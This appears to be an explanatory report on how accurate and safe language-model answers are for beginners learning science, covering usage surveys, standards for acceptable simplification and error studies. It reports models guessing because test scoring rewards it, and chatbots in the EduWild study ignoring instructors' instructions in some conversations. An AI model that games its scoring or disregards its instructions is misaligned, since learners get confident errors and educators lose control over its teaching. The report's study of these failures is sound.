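# Language models as science tutors for beginners: how accurate and how safe their answers are

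## How beginners use language models to learn science

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and then train further to answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, as do the summaries above Google's search results and a growing number of voice assistants. Children, school students and adults new to a subject ask these tools to explain basic science, such as why it rains, how fish breathe under water, or why a bulb lights up when someone flips the switch. Many of these users are beginners, meaning they do not yet know enough about the topic to check an answer unaided.

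### How a model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually one of the likelier ones), adds it to the text and starts again. After "water vapour cools and", the token "condenses" gets a high probability and "sings" next to none. The probability of a whole answer of *n* tokens to a question *q* is the product

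p(w₁ | q) × p(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given the question and everything generated before it. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over books, web pages and other text. They adjust its internal numbers, of which there are billions, so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. Nobody enters facts about rain. But guessing the next word of a meteorology textbook takes more than grammar, and a model that becomes good at it picks up a great deal of meteorology along the way.

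After pretraining alone, a model may respond to a question with more questions, because the exam papers in its training text list one question after another. Developers therefore train it on sample answers, ask people which of two answers they prefer, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. People tend to choose clear and confident answers, and a rater who knows little about clouds cannot tell when an answer about them is wrong. Developers also train current models on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and have them write out long working before they reply. This has made models much more accurate, but it helps less directly with explanations in words, which are harder for a program to mark than a sum.

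Many chatbots can also search the web. The model generates a query, then ordinary software fetches some pages and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model still generates the answer token by token. A good page makes a true answer more likely, though the model can garble its contents, and a bad page can make the answer worse.

A child who asks a language model what clouds are made of might be told "tiny droplets of liquid water", which is right for most low clouds, or "water vapour", which is wrong because vapour is an invisible gas. Both phrases are common in ordinary writing, and the model produces either one by calculating which words are likely to come next. These probabilities carry some information about truth, but they also reflect how common a wording is, and the child never sees them. Developers also train models to say "I'm not sure", but that is generated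 text too, and it does not reliably appear where the errors are. True and false answers come in the same tone, so the child cannot use tone to tell them apart.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a model generates without support. The word fits something the model has made up, such as an experiment, better than a popular mistake it repeats, as with the cloud of vapour. The origin of the error hardly matters to a learner, and the broader term "plausible error" covers both kinds, since it means a false or misleading statement that reads like a correct one.

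### Explainers and tutors

When a child asks "why does it rain?", a chatbot can respond in two different ways. One is to act as an explainer and answer directly. Sunlight evaporates water from seas and soil, the moist air rises and cools, and the vapour condenses on specks of dust to form cloud droplets. The droplets collide and merge until the rising air can no longer hold them up, and they fall. The child gets this explanation within seconds and can choose whether to pursue the question further.

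A tutor leads the learner through a task with hints, questions and feedback. In a lesson on clouds, it might start by asking what happens to a cold bathroom mirror during a hot shower. If the child replies that it fogs up, the tutor asks where that water came from, and then what water could collect on high in the sky. A child who thinks clouds are bags of water that burst needs a different next question from one who already suspects that the air up there is cold.

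The same model can explain or tutor, depending on its instructions, and it can make mistakes in either role. If an explanation is wrong, the child can at least reread it or show it to a parent. A model acting as a tutor can also misjudge the child's reply. If it praises the child's bursting-bag explanation of rain, it harms the child's understanding without stating anything false about rain itself.

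Computer tutors are much older than language models. In the 1970s, Allan Collins and Albert Stevens, at the American firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, worked on WHY, a program that questioned students about the causes of rainfall, guided by a hand-written account of how rain forms. In later programs, such as Cognitive Tutor, for algebra, and AutoTutor, which covered physics among other subjects, developers also wrote the material in advance, including the problems, hints and expected wrong answers. They could check all of it before students used the program. Any mistake was the same for every student, so one teacher could find it and one correction could remove it. A language model writes a new answer each time, so when two children ask the same question, perhaps only one gets a wrong answer.

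Older tutoring programs covered few topics, partly because developers often estimated that each hour of teaching took 200 hours or more to build. A child who asked about rainbows during a lesson on rain got no answer. A chatbot will answer questions about either, at any hour and in many languages, which helps explain why learners switched.

Most beginners have turned to general chatbots rather than dedicated AI tutors. *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media, found that 68% of those who use AI for schoolwork use multipurpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 14% use tutors such as Khanmigo. Companies have responded with learning modes, which make a general chatbot behave more like a tutor. According to *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* by the education blogger Pedro (2026),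 OpenAI's Study Mode aims to give hints, questions and intermediate steps instead of an immediate answer. Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode, both from 2025, take the same approach.

Learners can usually leave a learning mode. Study Mode regularly offers a "Show me the answer" option, which Pedro singles out as its weak spot. The model generates the hints in a learning mode just as it generates its other answers, so nobody has read them beforehand, unlike the hints in Cognitive Tutor.

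### Who asks, and for what

The fullest recent figures for the United States come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two thirds had used a chatbot, and three quarters had met the AI summaries in search results, which give a child an explanation without any decision to consult a chatbot. Among those who used AI at all, 85% used it for help with schoolwork and 48% did so at least weekly. Use rises steeply with age:

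| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Use AI for schoolwork (of those who use AI) | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Use AI for schoolwork daily (of those who use AI) | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| Would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |

Teenagers use AI for schoolwork in different ways. In the Common Sense Media survey of teenagers, 63% of those who used AI for schoolwork got answers from it, and 25% sometimes handed in an answer unchanged. But 77% also used it without asking for the answer, for instance to get started or to get feedback on their own attempt. Two thirds agreed that AI helped them understand the work and not just finish it faster, though this is their own impression and the survey did not test their understanding.

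British figures look similar. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in November that eight in ten UK children use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, and 53% of the children who used chatbots did so for schoolwork or homework (Children of the Digital Age, *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework*, 2026). Earlier research, which Ofcom summarised in May, had put AI use among 8- to 17-year-olds at 56% (*Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation*, 2026). Some of the increase is probably growth, but some may come from differences in the questions and in who answered them, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

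For *Children's Media Lives 2026* (2026), a study commissioned by Ofcom, Revealing Reality interviewed British children about their media habits. Arjun, 14, went to ChatGPT when he wanted a deeper answer about something niche, and believed that it scanned the whole internet in seconds to compile one. Angus, 13, preferred Google's AI summary to opening several websites. Both used AI as an explainer in place of a search engine. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 153 middle-school students in China and interviewed some of them, found a similarly practical attitude. The students used chatbots mainly to look things up and polish their writing.

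These figures cover all schoolwork, so the share that concerns science is unknown. There is even less evidence about adults teaching themselves science.

In a Common Sense Media poll, 29% of American parents with a child aged 8 or under said the child had used AI for school-related learning (reported in THE Journal's *Research*, 2025). A child who cannot yet read or type can still talk to a voice assistant.

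Young children ask voice assistants about science. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, cite an earlier study that gave smart speakers to 18 families with children aged 5 or 6. Science and technology made up 24% of the children's questions, while practical matters such as the weather made up 18%. In their own two experiments, they tested whom 310 American children aged 4 to 6 would rather ask. On a video call, an experimenter showed each child a picture of a familiar voice assistant (Alexa, Siri or Google Home) beside a picture of another child or, in the second experiment, a teacher. The child chose whom to ask about five topics, one of which was why it rains. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each source. One explanation gave a real reason, such as that the lights come on because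 the circuit is complete and electricity flows. The other was circular, such as that the lights come on because the switch is on and gives us light.

The children preferred to ask the assistant, and preferred its explanations, whether the alternative was a child or a teacher. They rated its explanations as good even when these were circular, but split evenly on whether a teacher's circular explanations were good. When the teacher gave the better explanations, the children no longer favoured the assistant as the one better at science questions, and six-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did. The set-up may have favoured the assistant, because each child saw the assistant they knew best but only a picture representing "a teacher". A circular explanation is also empty rather than false. Still, children as young as four were inclined to trust a machine on the kind of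 question that language models now answer.

### Why the beginner is the hard case

The learners who most need an explanation are the least able to tell whether it is sound, because they lack the knowledge to check it against. A meteorologist who reads that clouds consist of vapour sees the error at once, but a ten-year-old would have to consult another source, make an observation or ask someone who knows. These checks take more effort, and nothing in the answer seems to call for it.

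Common Sense Media found that 35% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork took an answer and then fixed or improved it using what they knew. This is a sensible approach for students who know something about the subject, but it offers little to beginners. Another 43% used AI to check answers they had worked out themselves. A beginner who does this could abandon a correct answer because of a plausible error by the chatbot.

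*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) points out that human tutors ask what a vague question means, help to sharpen it, and check afterwards whether the learner has understood. Models often answer the literal question directly and confidently, even when it is a poor one. Learners must then steer the conversation and judge the answers themselves, and novices are still developing the skills to do so. This argument applies most strongly to models used as explainers. A model that tutors well asks some of these questions, but a beginner cannot easily check its feedback either.

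In the Common Sense Media survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, AI users who struggled with maths were also more likely to use AI for schoolwork at least weekly (55%, against 46% of other AI users). The gap is modest, the finding concerns maths rather than science, and the survey cannot show whether the difficulty or the frequent use came first. But it suggests that many frequent users have little knowledge to check AI's answers against.

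Few children seem to expect AI to give wrong answers. Only 35% of those in the same survey rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. That statement is too simple, since current models can often spot a falsehood when asked to, but a child who accepts it has little reason to look anything up. Most of the children Revealing Reality interviewed accepted AI answers without checking sources, and they generally treated ordinary search results the same way. In the Common Sense Media survey, though, 58% of children would ask a trusted adult first for help with schoolwork. Some adults also warn children about AI. Caleb, who is 9, told Revealing Reality that his teacher had ruled out ChatGPT because AI makes mistakes, which he took to mean "mistakes with spellings and stuff". Chatbots rarely misspell words, so a child looking for spelling mistakes would miss a factual error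 such as the claim that clouds are made of water vapour.

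## What makes an explanation accurate enough for a beginner

School science includes many statements that are not strictly true. Teachers say that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle and that electrons travel round the nucleus of an atom in rings. The Earth's orbit is slightly oval and electrons do not follow fixed paths, but few people would want a chatbot to explain quantum mechanics to a ten-year-old. Marking a model's answers against the fullest scientific account would fail almost every good answer for a child. The standard needs to accept simplifications such as the circular orbit and still reject errors such as the claim that clouds are made of water vapour.

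### Five kinds of answer

Suppose a ten-year-old asks what happens to the water level in a glass when a floating ice cube melts. The level stays the same, but a chatbot could answer her in at least five ways:

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct explanation | It stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and it melts into exactly that much water. |
| Acceptable simplification | It stays the same. Ice shrinks as it melts, by just as much as was sticking out of the water. |
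| Vague or circular explanation | It stays the same, because of density. |
| Plausible error | It rises, because the melting ice adds water to the glass. |
| Right answer with wrong reasons | It stays the same, because ice takes up the same space as the water it came from. |

The correct explanation gives the child a cause she can apply to new cases. With some help, she could work out that a melting iceberg raises the sea very slightly, because its fresh water takes up more room than the same weight of salt water. The simplification leaves out the weights, so its prediction is right for drinks but slightly wrong for the iceberg.

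The answer "because of density" contains nothing false, but it doesn't tell the child how density keeps the water level the same when the ice melts, and she is no better able to answer the next question. Young children also often accept circular answers, such as that the level stays the same because melting ice does not change it.

The last two rows of the table both contain a false statement, but one is much easier to discover. A child who expects the level to rise can find her mistake by watching a glass for half an hour. A child who thinks ice and water take up equal space gets this question right, and a teacher who marks only the conclusion marks her correct. She discovers her mistake when she leaves a full bottle of water in the freezer and it cracks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a similar case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard.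 Someone who blames an arsonist after faulty wiring burns down their house is right that it burned down but does not understand why.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions

The freezer example suggests testing any explanation by whether a learner who believes it would make wrong predictions in situations she will meet. To apply this test, a marker has to know something about the learner as well as the science.

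The electron-shell model is accurate enough for a beginner learning simple bonding because its predictions on that topic are right. Pupils of about 14 learn that electrons circle the nucleus in shells, that in the lighter elements the first shell holds two electrons and the next ones eight, and that atoms react so as to end up with full outer shells. Physicists instead describe electrons as spread over regions where they are more or less likely to be found. But a pupil who believes the school model correctly predicts that sodium will give its one outer electron to chlorine, which has room for one, that magnesium, which has two to give, will combine with two chlorine atoms, and that carbon will form four bonds. Outside simple bonding, she would go wrong on iron, which forms two common kinds of charged atom, and on the shape of methane, which is a pyramid but is drawn flat in her book.

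Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which gives each hemisphere in turn a higher Sun and longer days. They are easily mistaken for an effect of the Earth's distance from the Sun, since that distance does vary and anyone who moves towards a fire gets warmer. If distance were the cause, the whole planet would have summer at once, but in January Sydney is hot while London is cold. A British child who has seen Australians on the beach at Christmas already knows of this counterexample. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, at about 147 million kilometres, compared with 152 million in July.

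A learner who thinks distance from the Sun causes the seasons can hold on to that belief after hearing about the Earth's tilt. She may decide that the tilt brings the northern half of the Earth closer to the Sun in June. She then correctly predicts that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, but for the wrong reason, and only arithmetic will reveal the mistake. The tilt can make one place closer to the Sun than another by less than the Earth's width, which is under 13,000 kilometres. Between July and January, the whole planet moves about 5 million kilometres closer to the Sun. If distance caused the seasons, the tilt would make no noticeable difference.

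"The wing pushes air down, and the air pushes the wing up" is a shorter and better explanation of flight for a beginner than the one teachers and textbooks long gave. They said that air travels further over the curved top of a wing than underneath, so it must move faster to meet the lower air at the back edge. Faster air has lower pressure, so the wing rises. The air above does move faster and its pressure is lower, which may be why the explanation lasted so long. But the two streams don't have to meet, and in wind tunnels the air above reaches the back edge first. A child who believes the explanation should also expect a flat wing to give no lift and an aeroplane to be unable to fly upside down, yet paper aeroplanes have flat wings and stunt pilots fly upside down.

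As it stands, the test can pass an explanation that teaches the learner nothing. A child who believes that the level stays the same "because of density" makes no wrong predictions from this belief, because she can't use it to predict anything new. The marker also has to check whether the learner can now work out something that she couldn't before. This check also rules out a true answer that is far too advanced for her, because she takes nothing usable from it.

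A harder problem is that a simplification can be harmless when a student learns it but mislead her years later. An 11-year-old might learn that breaking down food releases the energy stored in it. This does her no harm, because she correctly predicts that eating gives her energy and that a burning peanut can heat water. At 16 she learns that chemical bonds hold atoms together and has to work out the energy change when hydrogen reacts with chlorine. For one mole of each gas (the standard amount in which chemists count), breaking the bonds takes 436 + 243 = 679 kilojoules. Forming the new bonds in hydrogen chloride releases 864, so the reaction releases 185 overall. If she still believes that breaking things down releases energy, she gets every sign wrong. She predicts that the mixture will absorb 185 kilojoules and turn cold, but it releases that energy as heat and explodes in strong sunlight.

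Whether the sentence about food was accurate enough at 11 depends on how many years "cases she will meet" covers. If it covers only the current school year, a teacher can accept the sentence and leave a colleague to correct it five years later. If it covers a whole lifetime, almost no explanation is accurate enough, and electron shells fail as soon as the student reaches university. A workable rule between these extremes is that later teachers should be able to add to a statement or limit where it applies, without having to reverse it. Electron shells meet this condition because a student who learns the modern picture still counts outer electrons. The sentence about food doesn't meet it, but "Food joins with oxygen in your body, and that gives out energy" is just as easy and is still true at 16. When two sentences are equally simple, the one that will stay true for longer is better, especially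 from a chatbot, which seldom has information about what its user will study next.

### Why misconceptions resist correction

Reversing a belief is harder than adding to one. In science education, a misconception is a stable false idea about how something works that leads to wrong predictions. A single wrong answer does not show that a learner has one. A child who thinks the Moon is 1,000 kilometres away has a fact wrong, and one correction may be enough. But a child who thinks that things keep moving only while something pushes them will make the same mistake about footballs, bicycles and planets. A misconception is an idea a learner holds, so a plausible error in a chatbot's answer is not itself a misconception. The child may forget the error, but it may also confirm an idea she already had.

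Everyday experience supports many misconceptions. A toy car stops soon after a child stops pushing it, because of friction she cannot see, so she may conclude that things move only while they are pushed. Children also interpret what they hear using what they already believe. A child who sees that the ground is flat may picture a plate when told that the Earth is round.

Students may keep a misconception even after a successful lesson. Kelemen (2019), reviewing research on how children learn counterintuitive science, reports that the ways of explaining things that underlie many misconceptions appear early in childhood. Theories that students learn later exist alongside the misconceptions and compete with them rather than replacing them. This would explain how someone can attribute the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis in an exam and still tell a friend that they are caused by the Earth's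 distance from the Sun.

Natural selection is a well-studied case. In a cold place, animals that happen to have thicker fur survive more often and leave more young, so thick fur becomes more common over the generations. A common misconception is that the animals grow thicker fur because they need it. Earlier studies cited by Kelemen et al. (2014) found that students improve only modestly even after extended teaching. American guidelines put off the full mechanism until ages 13 to 18, on the assumption that younger children must first learn isolated parts of it, such as the link between food and survival (Kelemen et al., 2013, a manuscript of the same study). The researchers instead explained the whole mechanism to young children in picture storybooks, and the children were able to learn the basics. Leaving out half of a mechanism is therefore not always the safer way to simplify it, since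 the child may fill the gap with "because they need it".

Some researchers doubt that beginners' ideas are so stable. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, has argued since the 1980s that beginners have many small intuitions, such as "closer means stronger", and put an answer together from them when asked. On this view, a child may have no theory of the seasons until she hears the question. Her intuition about closeness is right for fires and lamps, and she needs to learn where it stops applying. A chatbot that tells her the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer still encourages her to apply it where it doesn't hold.

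### Lies-to-children and useful falsehoods

In the 1990s, the biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart wrote about the "lie-to-children", a simplified and often technically false statement that teachers use as a first step. The term became widely known through *The Science of Discworld*, which they wrote with the novelist Terry Pratchett. They kept the word "lie" on purpose but insisted that the reasons for telling it were good. The term is too broad, because it covers both electron shells and the stork that brings babies, although only the shells help a child make useful predictions. The justification for the lie also depends on a teacher who knows the fuller account and will teach it later, and a child who asks a chatbot a single question may never get that later lesson.

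Philosophers disagree about whether believing a useful falsehood can help a person understand something. The best-known defender of such falsehoods is Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, who calls them "felicitous" and considers them "true enough" for their purpose (Elgin, *True Enough*, 2004). She argues against the view that understanding is factive, meaning that all or most of the beliefs that make it up must be true.

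One of Elgin's main examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which links the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). The law describes molecules that have no size and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but chemists use the law to understand real gases. Astronomers likewise treat planets as points when they calculate orbits, an example that appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *True Enough*, a review of Elgin's later book of the same name. In her own summary of that book, Imperfect Cognitions' *True Enough* (2017), Elgin adds that scientists expect better models, not the complete truth, to replace the present ones. She concludes that if science gives us understanding, understanding cannot consist only of truths.

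Elgin (2022) also thinks that leaving out detail can be a gain. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* describes how physicists model a dripping tap. They treat the water about to break off as a line with no width, and they ignore gravity. This lets them see why drops of different liquids have the same shape at the moment of breaking. A full calculation, even if it were possible, would hide that pattern among details of the nozzle and the flow. Similarly, when a child asks about rain, an answer with many qualifications can hide the main point.

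Her second argument comes from school. An eight-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, and certainly more than one who believes they descended from butterflies. Yet on Elgin's account the first belief is false, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Many biologists would call that ancestor an ape, so the example is less clear than her argument needs. Teachers routinely start with rough statements like this and refine them, which fits her earlier view, in *Education and the Advancement of Understanding* (Elgin, 1999), that learners build on what they think they know.

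Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, replies that a falsehood improves understanding only through the true beliefs that come with it. A child who hears that humans descended from apes usually also concludes that humans had non-human ancestors, that people and apes have much in common, and that the change was gradual. If two children believe the sentence about apes but one thinks the change took place overnight, the other understands evolution better. A child who already has all the true beliefs and learns only the false sentence understands no more than before. Ross sees the falsehood as a convenient way to convey truths, as when a man from Espoo tells a London bartender that he comes from nearby Helsinki. The bartender, who has never heard of Espoo, correctly gathers that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters.

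Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, make a similar case about gases. A more accurate equation is

PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …,

where N is the number of molecules, k is a constant, and the terms with B and C allow for forces within pairs and triplets of molecules. In a thin, hot gas the volume is large, so these terms shrink almost to nothing and the ideal gas law is left. A chemist could therefore learn from the accurate equation that the forces hardly matter, and the false assumption merely saves her effort. Elgin would answer that seeing the pattern is part of understanding and no mere convenience. For a ten-year-old the dispute is rather academic, since she cannot do the longer calculation at all.

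Scientists know that the ideal gas is a fiction. Nawar (2019) points out in *Veritism refuted?* that a person can reason with a falsehood without believing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a scientist who took the ideal gas law as literal fact would have a defective understanding of gases. A child who reads that electrons circle the nucleus is in the same position unless someone tells her that this is a model. A few words can fix this, such as "chemists draw atoms like this because it helps them count electrons".

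Carter and Gordon ask why people look to the facts when they argue about who understands something, if understanding needs no truth at all. Elgin can reply that facts still constrain her useful falsehoods, because theories that contain them have consequences that scientists can test. She and her critics agree closely enough for a teacher's purposes, since both would keep the electron shells and discard the closer Sun. Ross's two children also show that a marker should check what else a learner is likely to conclude from the sentence.

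### What a factual-accuracy score leaves out

A marker who only counts false statements would accept "because of density" as an explanation. A marker who checks only final answers would pass a child who gives the right answer but thinks ice and water take up equal space. A very strict marker would reject the simplified model of electron shells. None of the three would notice if the learner could not follow the explanation.

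*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguished incorrect content from content that was incomplete or imprecise and from explanations at the wrong level. The study analysed 900 conversations between adults, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that university and college educators had set up, most of them running on Claude models. An AI judge, which had agreed closely with human coders on a sample of 45 conversations, looked for 29 kinds of failure. It found incorrect content in 10.1% of conversations. Incomplete or imprecise content, such as an account of photosynthesis that leaves out light, occurred in no more than 10%. The same was true of explanations at the wrong level, such as one that uses limits to explain division to someone who has never seen a fraction.

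Overload was much more common than incorrect content. In 27.1% of conversations, the chatbot gave too much at once for the learner or the task. The researchers give the example of a 600-word reply to "what is a variable?" that introduces six new terms. Even if every conversation with incorrect content was also overloaded, at least 17% of all conversations had too much content but no error that the judge could find. Those conversations would have received full marks for factual accuracy. Only four of the 35 chatbots taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the users were adults, so the percentages may be different for school science. Children would probably find long answers even harder because they know fewer of the terms.

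An error rate also depends on which readers the markers have in mind. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave to 70 students on a practice exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. They deliberately counted as an error anything that might mislead or confuse a student in a first statistics course, and found errors in about 7% of the feedback. In 14 cases the model gave one valid formula for a statistic called chi-squared while explaining a different valid method. In six others it explained which measure of correlation suits which data but left out ranked data, such as school grades. An experienced statistician could fill in what was missing, but a first-year student might struggle to match the formula to the explanation.

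## How models get school science wrong, and how often

The best models of 2026 answer nearly all ordinary school science questions correctly. They make more mistakes when they have to explain an answer, read a diagram or respond to a child who has misunderstood something, and exam scores are a poor guide to how well they do these tasks.

### Exam questions and concept tests

Developers used to test models on school science. One popular set of questions, ARC, comes from multiple-choice American school tests for children of about 8 to 15. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, got 85% of ARC's harder questions right, and that its successor GPT-4 got 96%. GPT-4 also scored 5, the top mark, in the Advanced Placement biology exam, which ambitious American students take at about 17. In the chemistry exam it scored 4, while GPT-3.5 had scored 2. Because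 models were making so few mistakes, developers moved on to university and research questions, and they now rarely publish a score for school science.

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented in November 2026, provides the closest thing to a current score. The researchers tested up to 33 leading models, and the best answered between 88% and 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Climate science overlaps with school science in topics such as the greenhouse effect, but some of it is harder, so these scores probably understate how well the models would do on a typical science exam.

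The models did worse when a question required more reasoning. Even the strongest were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. This matters for schoolwork because pupils often have to decide what a set of results shows. Another question, which few school students would meet, was whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects. The models averaged 33.8% on this, about the same as random guessing.

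Accuracy also depended on the language. The models averaged 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A child who asks in Swahili gets a wrong answer almost twice as often as one who asks in English (21.7% against 11.4%).

ChatGPT's often-quoted score of 80% on "science" comes from a test in which it judged whether hypotheses from research papers were true or false. That task has little to do with schoolwork, and random guessing would score about 50%.

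Physics teachers have long known that students can pass physics exams with a poor grasp of the concepts. In 1992, David Hestenes and colleagues published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test without calculations in which many of the wrong options match common misconceptions. One question asks about the forces when a heavy lorry hits a small car. Many students who can recite Newton's third law say that the lorry pushes harder, although the two forces are equal. When the physicist Colin West gave models the test in 2023, GPT-3.5's answers resembled those of a student with a minimal understanding of mechanics, while GPT-4's came close to an expert's, with a few notable exceptions. But people have discussed the test online for decades, so the models' training data may have included some of the questions and answers.

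### Diagrams and graphs

West's models worked from text, but much of school science comes in pictures. In 2025, Gerd Kortemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a large collection of physics concept tests as images of the pages a student would see. In every subject except laboratory skills, it scored higher than the average undergraduate who had taken the relevant course. It did worse on questions that required interpreting a picture than on those it could answer from the text alone.

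Giulia Polverini and Bor Gregorcic had learned more about the reason a year earlier by giving ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, a test on graphs of motion. It scored about as well as high-school physics students. It usually proposed a sensible method and reasoned correctly, but often misread the graph.

Suppose a line on a distance-time graph reaches 12 metres after 4 seconds. The speed is the slope of the line, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 metres per second. A model that misreads the end of the line as 10 metres will calculate 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, even though its formula and arithmetic are correct and it explains clearly what a slope is. A child who checks the working will find nothing wrong with it, because the model's mistake was in reading the graph.

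A model typically handles a picture by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a list of numbers, and processing these along with the text. This works well for recognising a circuit diagram but less well for fine detail, such as whether a wire touches the battery, which decides whether the bulb lights up. Newer models read printed graphs much more reliably than GPT-4 did, but a child may send a crooked photo of a pencil sketch.

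### Right answers with wrong explanations

Most exam scores count only the final answer, but a beginner also reads the explanation, and any statement in it can be false. If each statement is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 10% of ten-statement explanations will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

The statistics exam at the University of Munich separates the two kinds of accuracy unusually well, because the software gave GPT-4 the lecturers' correct solutions. The model didn't have to work out any answers, only to explain them, yet 167 pieces of its feedback, about 7%, still contained an error. These were some of the most frequent:

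| What GPT-4 did | Pieces of feedback |
|---|---|
| Used figures from an earlier table after the exam had introduced a new one | 34 |
| Treated "children in the household, yes or no" as the number of children | 30 |
| Explained one method for chi-squared beside the formula for another | 14 |
| Rejected the correct answer "0.3021 euros" because the solution read "30 cents" | 10 |
| Described ranked categories as if they had no order | 8 |

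Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by their likely effect on students. Some are easy to spot and mainly cause frustration. A student who wrote 0.3021 euros will probably realise that the rejection is absurd, although one who was unsure of the answer might not. The researchers worry more about fluent explanations that contain a wrong concept, which a student may absorb without noticing. In the mix-up over children in the household, for example, the feedback took a number that compared households with and without children and treated it as the effect of each additional child.

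In the study, about 11% of the feedback on students' wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers. A likely reason is that to explain why an answer is wrong, the model has to work out what the student did as well as repeat the solution.

The exam took place in January 2024, and current models lose track of a table much less often. But newer models also make mistakes in teaching. Liu and colleagues found incorrect content, including miscalculations and wrongly marked answers, in 10.1% of the EduWild conversations. When the researchers collected the data in July 2026, most of the chatbots ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but some conversations dated from early 2025 and probably involved older models. The 10.1% is a rate per conversation and the 7% in Munich is a rate per piece of feedback, so they aren't directly comparable. A typical conversation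 contained three or four chatbot replies, so if errors were spread evenly, about 3% of replies would have contained one.

### Where the errors come from

Many plausible errors start in the training text, which contains both popular misconceptions and corrections of them. For generations, for example, textbooks printed a map of the tongue with sweetness at the tip and bitterness at the back, although every taste-sensitive part of the tongue can detect all the basic tastes. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of beliefs like this. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, because they were better at reproducing what people commonly write.

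Later training has corrected much of this, and a current model will usually call the tongue map a myth when a child asks about it. The model may be more likely to repeat the myth when the child asks for something else, such as a plan for a class experiment on taste. That request resembles old worksheets in the training text, many of which relied on the map.

Models also guess, partly because developers' tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Developers who train and choose models by such scores end up with models that guess. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set out this argument in 2025 and proposed penalising wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't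 know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner announces. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and answering pays only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

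A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. By OpenAI's figures, o4-mini answered 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly, and a later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined only 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%. These questions were deliberately obscure. Training text covers most school science well, so guessing is less of a problem when children ask why it rains than when they ask about unusual facts, such as how many teeth a snail has.

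One reason models misjudge a learner's level is that they have little to judge it by. The adults in EduWild typically wrote nine words per message and got 141 back. A nine-word question about photosynthesis could come from a ten-year-old or a biology student. A good human tutor would ask what the learner already knows, and teachers often tell their chatbots to do the same. But the chatbots in EduWild often skipped steps their teachers had asked for, such as an opening check-in or a closing summary. This was the most common failure, occurring in 53.8% of conversations, more than five times as often as incorrect content. In 16.6% of conversations, chatbots did something they had been explicitly told not to do, such as writing an essay. In 21.1%, they asked several questions at once and the learner answered at most one, which left the chatbot with less information about what the learner understood.

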